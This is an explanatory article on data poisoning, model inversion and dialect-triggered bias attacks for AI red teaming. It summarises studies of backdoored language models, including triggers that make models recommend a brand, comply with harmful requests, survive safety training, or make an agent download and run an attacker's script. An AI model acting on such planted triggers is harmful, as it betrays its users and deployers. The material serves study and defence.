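# Data poisoning, model inversion and bias-triggered attacks in AI red teaming

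## What are data poisoning, model inversion and bias-triggered attacks?

Data poisoning, model inversion and bias-triggered attacks all exploit what a machine-learning model has learned from data. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In model inversion, an attacker infers training data, or private attributes of the people in it, from the model's outputs or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A bias-triggered attack uses a dialect, a writing style or a mention of social identity to set off harmful or unequal behaviour. The field that studies such attacks, adversarial machine learning, is much older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first known poisoning attack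 to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Poisoning attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

Red teaming is testing a system by acting as an adversary would, within an agreed scope, to find failures before others do. A red team starts from a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and internal states, while one with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. Many real cases fall in between, and Vassilev and colleagues call such partial knowledge gray-box. For example, if a bank builds an assistant on a model that anyone can download, an outsider knows the weights the bank started with but not the final ones. Vassilev and colleagues concede that the white-box assumption is very strong but defend it as a test against the worst case. They regard black-box attacks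 as the most practical, since an attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have.

### How a model learns and what it puts out

During training, software repeatedly gives the model an example, measures how far the model's prediction is from the recorded answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The model's behavior therefore depends on the examples, including any that an attacker wrote.

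A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A bank's loan classifier might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return confidence scores of 0.83 for "will repay" and 0.17 for "will default". There is one score for each class, and the scores usually add up to 1. The bank may only care which score is higher, but the exact scores carry more information than the decision because they can change with the input even when the decision stays the same. Inversion attacks on classifiers often exploit that extra information.

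A language model puts out scores as well, over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage of tokens x₁ to xₙ is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In this formula, each probability depends on all the preceding text, so the dialect of a question can affect the answer just as its content can. The procedure also doesn't distinguish a general fact from a customer's phone number that appeared in the training text, and training makes both more likely as continuations.

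Developers train language models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant or agent using worked examples, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for completing tasks. The stages use different sources of data, and anyone who can write to one of those sources may be able to tamper with the model's training. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, defines training-data poisoning broadly to include adding, removing or changing samples, altering labels, and manipulating the feedback that a developer collects from users.

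### One bank, three attacks

Suppose a bank runs two models. One is a loan classifier that the bank trained on its own customer records. The other is a chat assistant, a pretrained language model that the bank trained further on public web pages about personal finance and on transcripts of old customer conversations.

A poisoner might target the public pages by adding text to some of them that ties a certain phrase to a fraudulent lender. The bank then collects the pages and trains on them. The assistant answers ordinary questions as well as before, so nobody at the bank notices. When a customer's question contains the phrase, the assistant recommends the lender. The phrase is a trigger, the feature of an input that activates the hidden behaviour. The behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the trigger is present. Poisoning doesn't always create a backdoor. It can also make a model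 worse overall, or change its answer in a few chosen cases without a trigger.

Testers usually report the strength of such an attack as its success rate, the share of test attempts that produce the attacker's intended result. If the assistant names the fraudulent lender in answer to 180 of 200 questions that contain the phrase, the rate is 90%. That number means little without the rate for questions that lack the phrase. If the assistant also named the lender in answer to 170 of 200 of those, the bank would have a serious problem, but the phrase would have little effect.

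In the inversion attack on the loan classifier, the attacker knows one customer's age, postcode and whether she repaid her loan, but not her income. The attacker submits her details with different incomes to find which one makes the classifier most confident of the actual outcome. If the model fitted her record closely, that income may be near the truth. It may also reflect only what people of her age in her postcode tend to earn, and much of the difficulty in judging inversion results is telling these two explanations apart.

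A bias-triggered attack could involve two customers who ask the assistant the same question about mortgages, one in Standard American English and one in African American English. The assistant steers the second customer towards a more expensive product. The dialect is a sociolinguistic trigger, meaning a dialect or style associated with a social group that changes the model's behaviour when it appears in the input. Someone may have planted this response by poisoning the transcripts, or the model may have learned it from ordinary text in which people treated speakers of that dialect worse, and the customer can't tell which.

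### How the categories overlap

Data poisoning is a route of attack, model inversion is a breach of confidentiality, and a sociolinguistic trigger is a condition under which some behaviour appears. Because these are different kinds of things, one incident can belong to more than one category.

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker aims to disrupt a system's availability, violate its integrity by making it produce the wrong results, or compromise privacy. Data poisoning appears under both availability and integrity. Their index for generative AI also lists backdoor poisoning under privacy, so an attacker might poison a model to make it leak information. Model inversion aims only to compromise privacy, and it can be used against a model whose training data nobody has tampered with.

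A sociolinguistic trigger can also reduce what the attacker has to control. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, because the attacker must plant the trigger and later present it. A dialect, unlike a secret phrase or a sticker on a road sign, seems not to require control of test data, because thousands of customers will type in it without prompting and become victims of the behaviour they set off. If the model learned the behaviour from ordinary data, the attacker does not need to control the training data either, and only has to find the weakness and use it. For example, an attacker who found that the assistant gave out account details more readily in one dialect than in another could write in that dialect.

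### Where the standard taxonomies put them

Three public classifications shape much of what security teams test for: the NIST taxonomy, ATLAS, and the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) published the current version of the Top 10 in August. All three classifications cover poisoning and privacy leaks, but none lists bias-triggered attacks as a category.

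| Attack | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data Poisoning, Targeted Poisoning, Backdoor Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning | Data and model poisoning |
| Model inversion | Reconstruction (predictive AI), Data Extraction (generative AI) | Invert AI Model, LLM Data Leakage | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Bias-triggered attack | No entry | No entry | No entry |

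The entries on one row differ somewhat in scope. MITRE uses "model inversion" to mean reconstructing training data from the confidence scores that a query interface returns. This fits the loan classifier well, but it fits a chatbot that returns only text poorly. MITRE's separate entry for leakage from language models covers training data, documents that the model can look up, and information from other users. Vassilev and colleagues do not use "model inversion" as a heading. They distinguish between reconstructing data, inferring a sensitive attribute of a record, and membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. OWASP's category is broader still, but it excludes the bank's loan classifier because OWASP's list concerns language-model applications.

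The boundaries of poisoning are also unclear. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from the previous edition of the list, includes manipulated "embedding data" along with pretraining and fine-tuning data. Embeddings are numerical representations of text, which many assistants use to find relevant documents while answering a question. An attacker who plants a false document among them changes the assistant's answers without changing the model, so MITRE lists that attack separately. The distinction matters to the bank because it can delete a bad document in a minute but may have to retrain a poisoned model.

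The catalogues also differ in how much they show about real use. MITRE grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, in rising order of real-world evidence. It grades training-data poisoning as realized, inserting a backdoor trigger as demonstrated, and model inversion as feasible. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists sensitive information disclosure second and poisoning fifth in the 2026 ranking. These orderings do not really conflict, because disclosure includes many leaks that don't reconstruct training data, and a low MITRE grade reflects the record of known cases rather than the damage a successful attack would do.

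The catalogues mention bias, but as a possible result of poisoning. The same 2025 OWASP entry lists "vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases" as the aims of a poisoner. ATLAS added bias only recently. The earlier definition, in MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, described embedded vulnerabilities that a trigger activates later, and the July 2026 text adds that poisoning may "introduce biased or unsafe behavior". However, the ATLAS entry for inserting a trigger applies only to predictive AI, such as classifiers, and describes a perceptual trigger, so it fits poorly when the trigger is a dialect in a message to a chatbot.

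The closest category in the NIST taxonomy to a planted sociolinguistic trigger is subpopulation poisoning, a form of targeted poisoning in which the attacker degrades a model's results for a whole group of inputs that share certain features. The two are very similar if those features correlate with a dialect. The taxonomy has no similar category for inherited bias. Vassilev and colleagues expressly exclude flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use, giving inaccuracy as their example.

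That exclusion is reasonable in a taxonomy of attacks, since inherited bias has no attacker until somebody exploits it, but it works less well in a test plan. A team working through any of these lists could look for a planted dialect trigger under poisoning and never check whether the model had acquired the same behaviour without poisoning. Some organisations will have a separate fairness team that runs that check, but in others nobody may be responsible for it.

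### Why prompting a finished chatbot is only part of the work

People usually picture red teaming as someone typing hostile questions into a chatbot to see what comes out. OWASP's guidance on AI security places this kind of test under *2. Input threats*, which covers attacks carried out by using a deployed system, such as manipulating its behaviour through prompts or extracting sensitive data. It places data poisoning under *3. Development-time threats*, which deals with the environment where engineers collect data and train models.

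A tester who works through prompts can see the effects of poisoning only by supplying the right trigger. If the trigger were a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion candidates, and the assistant would behave normally on practically all of them. Weeks of clean answers would therefore be very weak evidence that no backdoor exists. Testers have a better chance of finding one if they examine where the training data came from, who could edit it, and the model's internal states.

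A dialect trigger is much easier to activate, because testers need only write in the dialect, but it is also easier to overlook, because any single reply may look acceptable. A recommendation for an expensive mortgage shows nothing until the testers know what the assistant recommends to an otherwise identical customer who writes differently. Testers therefore have to compare replies across many pairs of messages, which is closer to running an experiment than to attempting a break-in.

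Model inversion can target the bank's loan classifier, which has no conversation window, instead of the chatbot. The attacker sends the classifier many routine-looking queries and analyzes the responses statistically. Testers also need the true records, because a language model can invent a convincing name and account number. Only a comparison with the training data shows whether the model leaked these details or made them up.

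Finally, the chatbot under test may not be the one that customers use. Downloadable models come packaged with templates that assemble the text the model receives. In July 2026 MITRE added a technique in which an attacker alters these templates but not the model's weights. If a bank ran an altered copy, every conversation could include hidden instructions, even if the original developer's red team had thoroughly tested the same weights and found nothing wrong.

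## How does poisoned data change what a model learns?

Data poisoning uses the developer's own training run to change a model's weights, whereas altering a chat template leaves them unchanged. The training software treats a poisoned example like any other, so the attacker has to find examples that produce the desired behaviour through ordinary weight updates.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

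Researchers write this as one optimisation problem nested inside another, known as bilevel optimisation. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, used it to put attacks on image classifiers into one framework. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, apply the same idea to large general-purpose models. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for

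D_p* = arg min over D_p of L_adv(θ*(D_p); D_target)

subject to

θ*(D_p) = arg min over θ of L_train(θ; D_clean ∪ D_p)

The second line describes how the developer trains the model. D_clean is the clean training data, D_p is the poisoned data, and ∪ combines the two into one dataset. θ stands for the model's weights, and L_train is the training loss, which measures the model's total error on the data. "Arg min over θ" means the weights that make this loss as small as possible. These weights, θ*(D_p), depend on the poisoned data because it was part of the training dataset.

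The first line describes the attacker's goal. D_target is the set of inputs the attacker cares about, and L_adv is the attacker's own loss, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants on those inputs. D_p* is the poison that minimizes L_adv. Usually the attacker can add at most m examples, or can change each existing example by at most a small amount ε, so that nobody notices. For the bank's chat assistant, D_target would be questions that contain the secret phrase, and L_adv would be low when the assistant recommends the fraudulent lender.

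Hardly anyone solves this problem exactly, because testing a single candidate for D_p would take a full training run, and an outsider rarely knows D_clean or the details of the model. According to Cinà and colleagues, in most black-box poisoning attacks the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, designs poison against it, and hopes that the poison transfers to the target model. Most of the attacks below replace the outer problem with a rule of thumb.

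### Four choices that define an attack

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, examined 65 papers and described each attack by four choices. The poison set is the data the attacker selects. The trigger function alters an input, for example by adding a phrase. The poison behaviour is the output the attacker wants. Deployment covers whether the attacker supplies only data or also controls the training, and whether the behaviour needs a trigger once the model is in use.

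If x is an input and y its correct answer, a poisoned example is (T(x), L(y)), where T is a function that may change the input and L is a function that may replace the answer. The attack is "clean-label" if L leaves the answer correct and "dirty-label" otherwise. Fendley and colleagues call T an identity trigger when it leaves the input unchanged, which in practice means there is no trigger. T can insert a fixed string, but it can also work on a concept or a writing style, so a dialect could become a trigger.

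Different choices give four main types of attack, shown here with the bank's two models.

| Type | Poison set | Trigger | Poison behaviour | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Loan records of many kinds | None | Wrong decisions on many applicants | Works on any application |
| Chosen input | A few records close to one applicant's | None | Approval of that applicant | Works when that person applies |
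| Backdoor | Transcripts that contain a phrase | The phrase | Recommendation of a fraudulent lender | Works when a message contains the phrase |
| False knowledge | Web pages about the lender | None | A claim that the lender has a licence | Works when a customer asks about the lender |

General degradation is the easiest to notice because it shows up in an ordinary accuracy test, while the other three can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. False knowledge doesn't fit neatly into the categories that Cinà and colleagues use for the older work on classifiers, which are indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks, but they report a real case that resembles it. A group of extremists uploaded pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as Jewish baby strollers, to poison Google's image search. Anyone who typed those words would see the result, without needing a secret string. Fendley and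 colleagues describe a similar attack on a language model, in which 100 to 500 politically slanted responses biased the model well beyond the topics of those examples. Testers can find such a falsehood with one plain question if they know what to ask.

### Flipping labels

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes only the recorded answers, not the inputs. An attacker with access to the bank's loan records might change "defaulted" to "repaid" for some customers. During training, each flipped record produces a large error, and the software reduces it by moving the boundary between the classes to better fit the false answers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) traces this line of work to experiments in 2011 on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. Carefully chosen flips damaged even classifiers trained with a method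 meant to resist bad data.

Spam filters were an early target because outsiders write much of their training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate mail significantly reduced detection. Attackers can also mislead a filter through the text of the emails. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) describes an attack on the filter SpamBayes in which the attack emails were labelled as spam but also contained harmless words and phrases. A filter that learns from word counts will then treat those words as evidence of spam and block legitimate messages.

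### Twenty reviews among ten thousand

A classifier that only counts words shows why a small amount of poison can be enough. Suppose it trains on 10,000 honest film reviews, half positive and half negative. For every word it calculates

odds = (positive reviews with the word + 1) / (negative reviews with the word + 1)

The added ones prevent a rare word from giving a result of zero or infinity. To score a new review, the classifier multiplies the odds of all its words. If the product is s, the estimated probability that the review is positive is s / (1 + s).

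Say that "dull" appears in 100 positive and 900 negative reviews. Its odds are 101/901, or 0.112, and a review whose other words are all neutral gets a 10% chance of being positive. The attacker adds 20 reviews with a positive label, each containing "dull" and an invented word found nowhere else. The odds for "dull" rise to 121/901, or 0.134, and the same review now gets a 12% chance, so it is still classified as negative.

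The odds for the invented word are (20 + 1)/(0 + 1), or 21. Only the poisoned reviews, which are 0.2% of the training data, contain the word, so the figure would still be 21 if there were ten million honest reviews instead of 10,000. A review with both "dull" and the invented word scores 0.134 × 21, or 2.8, which is a 74% chance of being positive. Overall accuracy barely changes, because ordinary test reviews don't contain the invented word and the odds for ordinary words have shifted only slightly.

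The attack would fail on a review with two words as negative as "dull", which would come out at 27% even with the invented word in it. The success rate depends on which reviews the testers pick. A neural network is also more complicated, since it doesn't keep a separate tally for each word and uses the same weights for many inputs, so experiments are needed to find out whether the lesson carries over.

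### BadNets and the first neural backdoors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that something very similar happens in neural networks that classify images. The attacker in this paper has more power than someone who can only slip data into a training set. The victim either pays an outside firm to train the network or downloads a finished one, and checks only its accuracy on held-out images. The attacker can therefore change the training settings too, and in some runs Gu and colleagues had to do so to make training work.

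"BadNets" tested this kind of attack on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers copied a random share of the training images, brightened one pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels, and retrained the network on all the images. That corner is dark in all the original images, so the bright mark could serve as a trigger. In one version, the false label was always the next digit up. The resulting network misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the poisoned copies, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of digits with the mark. Some filters in its first layer responded specifically to the mark.

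Gu and colleagues then used a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, with one of three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The poisoned networks classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the unpoisoned network, so the held-out test would have revealed little. They also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the trigger can work outside the dataset, but not how often. The backdoor still had some effect after they retrained a poisoned network on Swedish signs.

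Gu and colleagues reported that the digit attack worked even when only 10% of the training images were marked. That share is fifty times the one in the toy example and not small by later standards.

### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who looks through the BadNets training data will see stop signs labelled as speed limits. Clean-label attacks avoid this. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built one that causes a network to misclassify a single chosen image, which the attacker never has to alter. They made each poison image p by solving

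p = arg min over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target, say a picture of an aeroplane, and b is a base image from the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target, say a frog. The function f gives an image's features, the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, just before the layer that outputs a class. The double bars measure distance. Making the first term small gives the poison nearly the same features as the aeroplane, while the second term keeps its pixels close to the frog's. β sets the balance between the two terms.

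A person sees a frog in the poisoned image and correctly labels it "frog", but in the network's final layer the image lies among the aeroplanes. Training on it moves the decision boundary so that this spot falls on the frog side. The target lies almost exactly there, so it ends up on the frog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times on pictures of dogs and fish, each time with a different target and one poison image. It succeeded every time, while average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The conditions were very favourable because they retrained only the final layer, which had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training images and so could fit every image, including the poison. When they retrained all the layers of a different network, the early layers changed so that the network's internal representation of the poison frog moved back among those of the other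 frogs, while that of the target aeroplane stayed where it was. The attack then needed about 50 poison images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

Backdoors can also be planted using correctly labeled examples. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) altered images so that they still looked plausible but were hard for a network to classify, then added a trigger. The network came to rely on the trigger because it was easier to learn than the image content. In *Narcissus* (2022), researchers at Virginia Tech planted a clean-label backdoor by poisoning 0.05% of the training set, knowing only representative examples of the target class.

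Attackers usually have to poison more data if they keep the labels correct. Fendley and colleagues cite a method for language models that reached 90% success by poisoning 0.145% of a dataset with false labels, but needed 1.5%, about ten times as much, when the labels had to be correct.

### From pretraining to instruction tuning

In pretraining there are no separate labels to flip, because the text supplies its own answers. The loss for a passage is

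L = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

and it falls when the model gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. If planted documents follow a certain phrase with a certain claim, training makes the claim more likely after the phrase. When the phrase is rare elsewhere, little honest text pulls the other way, though only experiments can settle how many documents it takes.

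Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses worked examples, pairs each request with a model answer. The attacker can now choose the answer directly. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, wanted a model to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. They chose their poison with the help of a word-count classifier much like the one above. If w_T is the weight on the trigger, x_T the number of times it appears in an example, and s the example's total score, then for an example with a positive label

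∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + eˢ)

This quantity, the gradient, determines how much one example changes the trigger's weight. The change grows with the number of times the text mentions the trigger, and it is about twenty times larger when the classifier currently rates the text as negative (s = −3) than when it rates it as positive (s = 3). Poisoned examples therefore change the weight most when their labels contradict the model's current prediction, which is why false labels are so effective.

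Wan and colleagues poisoned five of ten training datasets and tested the model on thirteen others not used in training. The model classified negative texts about James Bond as positive 92.8% of the time after training with 100 falsely labelled poisoned examples, and 55.6% of the time when the poisoned examples were correctly labelled. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. The poisoning could even make the model classify "this talentless actor" as praise, so a few examples outweighed what it had learned about those words in pretraining.

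The 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of the training data, which contained roughly 500 examples from each of ten datasets. The model trained on this data for ten passes. After two passes, the attack succeeded only 21.4% of the time, while normal accuracy was already within 4.5 percentage points of its final level. The model seems to learn the general task before the exceptions.

In another experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task whenever the trigger appeared. A set of 756 poisoned examples had almost no effect when drawn from just two tasks, but seriously harmed performance on unfamiliar tasks when drawn from dozens, because models that generalise well from varied instructions also generalise from varied poisoned examples.

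More recent work has made the triggers look natural. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent write poisoned examples around ordinary phrases, so that a request mentioning fast food, for instance, would bring up a particular brand. They reported success rates above 90% with 200 examples, on models including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-4o. In the brand experiment, those 200 were a fifth of the tuning data. With 10 examples, or 1%, success ranged from 31% for Qwen to 61% for Llama. Older attacks with fixed strings did about as well with 200 examples, so the natural phrases mainly made the poisoned examples harder to spot. The bank's customers would also type such phrases unprompted, just as they would write in a dialect.

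### Preferences and rewards

After instruction tuning, developers often collect pairs of answers and ask people which one is better. In a common method, they use these choices to train a reward model, which gives an answer A to a given prompt a score R(A) such that

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. An attacker can distort the scores by swapping the winner and loser in some pairs, without writing any text, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the distorted scores favor.

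In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) imagined a dishonest annotator who wants longer answers because many providers charge by the token. Their method, RankPoison, flips 5% of the preference pairs. It picks pairs in which the longer answer lost and avoids those where a flip would most disturb the reward model's safety judgements. The resulting model gave longer answers than a model trained on unaltered data to 73.1% of prompts, and average answer length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. When the flips were chosen at random from pairs where the longer answer had lost, the model gave longer answers to only 57.1% of prompts, and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for RankPoison.

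Wang and colleagues also tried a backdoor triggered by questions that begin with "How", but it affected other questions too. Answers grew longer for 70.2% of the "How" questions and 54.4% of the others. Harmful answers to the others rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, which a routine safety test might well have caught. The attacker also needed to see the whole preference dataset, which a single annotator wouldn't. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that poisoning the reward model affects the later reinforcement learning only indirectly, which weakens the attack.

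Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models trained mainly in this way. In one attack, they edited the preferred answers in 3% of the data to mention a chosen name, such as Tesla, and added a trigger to the prompts. They measured success as the rate of mentions with the trigger minus the rate in a clean model. Averaged over four names, this difference ranged from under 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 percentage points for Qwen-1.5-14B.

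Fu and colleagues then varied the share of poison, r, and found that the frequency of mentions, f, followed a log-linear rule:

log f = a × r + b

For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, a was 143.37 and b was −7.41. The researchers took this to mean that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but the equation suggests a more cautious reading. If the logarithm is natural, small doses have little effect and the effect then climbs steeply: poison at 0.1% of the data multiplies the frequency by only 1.15, at 1% by about 4, and at 3% by about 74.

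The rule is also approximate. For Llama-3-8B and the name Trump, it predicts an impossible frequency of 189% at a dose of 3%, so the curve must flatten below that dose. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, it predicts about 6%, but the main experiment measured 65%. The choice of trigger can matter more than the dose. With Llama-3-8B and the same amount of poison, an ordinary closing question as the trigger gave 5.6% success for Tesla, while a phrase unrelated to the conversation gave 93.6%.

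Fu and colleagues put the years 2024 and 2025 in poisoned training prompts, and 2022 and 2023 in clean ones. The models then also gave unhelpful answers to prompts that mentioned 2026 or 2027, although neither year had appeared in training. Inputs that the attacker never planted can therefore trigger a backdoor, and searching the training data for the exact trigger would miss them.

It remains unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. They were in Wan and colleagues' James Bond experiment, but in the attack on arbitrary tasks the largest model was the most resistant. Fu and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose from 8% for the smallest Qwen-2.5 model to 78% for the one with 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights), then fell to 54% at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was more resistant. All these models are small compared with current commercial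 systems, so extrapolating either trend to those systems would be risky.

Wang and Luan review later evidence that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can remove a model's refusals, and that unusual but harmless-looking examples can weaken safety about as much, with no attacker involved. If the bank's assistant became careless after training on old customer transcripts, testers could not tell from its behaviour alone whether someone had tampered with the data. They would have to examine the transcripts, and perhaps retrain without the suspicious ones to see whether the behaviour disappears.

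## How much poisoned data is enough, and does its effect survive later training?

Many of the experiments described so far poisoned 1% or more of a small dataset. An outsider would struggle to do that to a pretraining corpus. Even 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, and the developer's next corpus may be larger. But if an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, it gets easier as corpora grow, because the same number of documents is enough and the attacker has more places to put them. The effect also has to survive post-training, which uses mostly clean data.

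### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each corpus and ran every combination with three random seeds, which determine things like a model's starting weights.

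The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger string and to write normally otherwise. This is more of a nuisance than a danger, but researchers can measure it in a pretrained model without any post-training. Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which for a passage of n tokens is

perplexity = P(x₁, …, xₙ)^(−1/n)

If every token in a passage had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. The researchers counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

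The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The backdoor emerged at a similar stage of training in small and large models, especially with 500 documents, which suggests it depended on how many poisoned documents a model had seen so far.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.007% of the smallest corpus and 0.00016% of the largest, or about one token in 620,000. The result barely changed even though the poisoned share fell by a factor of 43. (The 0.0035% that Souly and colleagues give for their smallest model refers to its standard corpus of 12 billion tokens.)

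"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the experiment tested only three doses. The minimum number of poisoned documents lies between 100 and 250, and it could have risen within that range undetected. A slow rise would matter for a corpus of many trillions of tokens.

### Why clean text does little to dilute the poison

The likely explanation is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to change what a language model writes after it. The same explanation applies to the invented word in the film-review classifier.

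Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour. They continued training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, using poisoned data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poison made up 0.1% to 5% of the data, but the attack's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers packed many of them into one batch, the group of examples used for a single weight update. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

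They also poisoned fine-tuning data so that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, and they got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. However, the added clean data consisted of harmless requests. The number of refusals of harmful requests always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer could counteract the poisoned examples with many more refusals.

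Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training, and do not know whether more complex behaviours need more poison. When they trained the language-switching models on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour in a model fresh from pretraining, while most people use models that have also been through post-training.

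### What post-training removes

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that later safety training could fail to remove them, particularly from larger models. But they added the poisoned data after pretraining and in large amounts, which is hard for an outsider to do.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, started from pretraining instead. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, and then put them through clean instruction tuning and preference training. They tried four behaviours separately:

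- producing gibberish after a trigger
- repeating the private text in a prompt after a trigger
- complying with harmful requests after a trigger
- favouring one product or false fact over another, without any trigger

Every attack except harmful compliance survived later training. The gibberish attack was the strongest, working on up to 100% of prompts, while the same models wrote normally without the trigger. The models poisoned to comply with harmful requests were not consistently less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern. Safety training may also have counteracted this backdoor more than the gibberish one, because it deals directly with harmful requests.

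Zhang and colleagues then reduced the amount of poisoned data in the gibberish attack. The attack clearly persisted when this data made up 0.001% of the corpus (a million tokens), but not at the next lower rate (100,000 tokens). In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attack failed with about 168,000 poisoned tokens and succeeded with 420,000. The two studies therefore roughly agree on how much poisoned data the attack needs, although only Zhang and colleagues tested it after post-training.

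### A backdoor that runs commands

A backdoor that makes an agent run commands is much more useful to an attacker than one that makes a model produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of the Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (B) on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% poison. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands, using three stages of clean post-training: worked examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time without touching the model again.

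Hu and colleagues compared two triggers, a rare string and an ordinary string. The rare string was an odd run of characters that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The ordinary string was a file path containing a company's name, which could turn up in a user's own request. They tested each trigger on about 1,000 prompts, with 32 attempts per prompt. The table gives averages over three training runs, measured after all post-training.

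| Trigger | Model size | Success in a single attempt | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4B | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4B | 1.8% | 10.5% |

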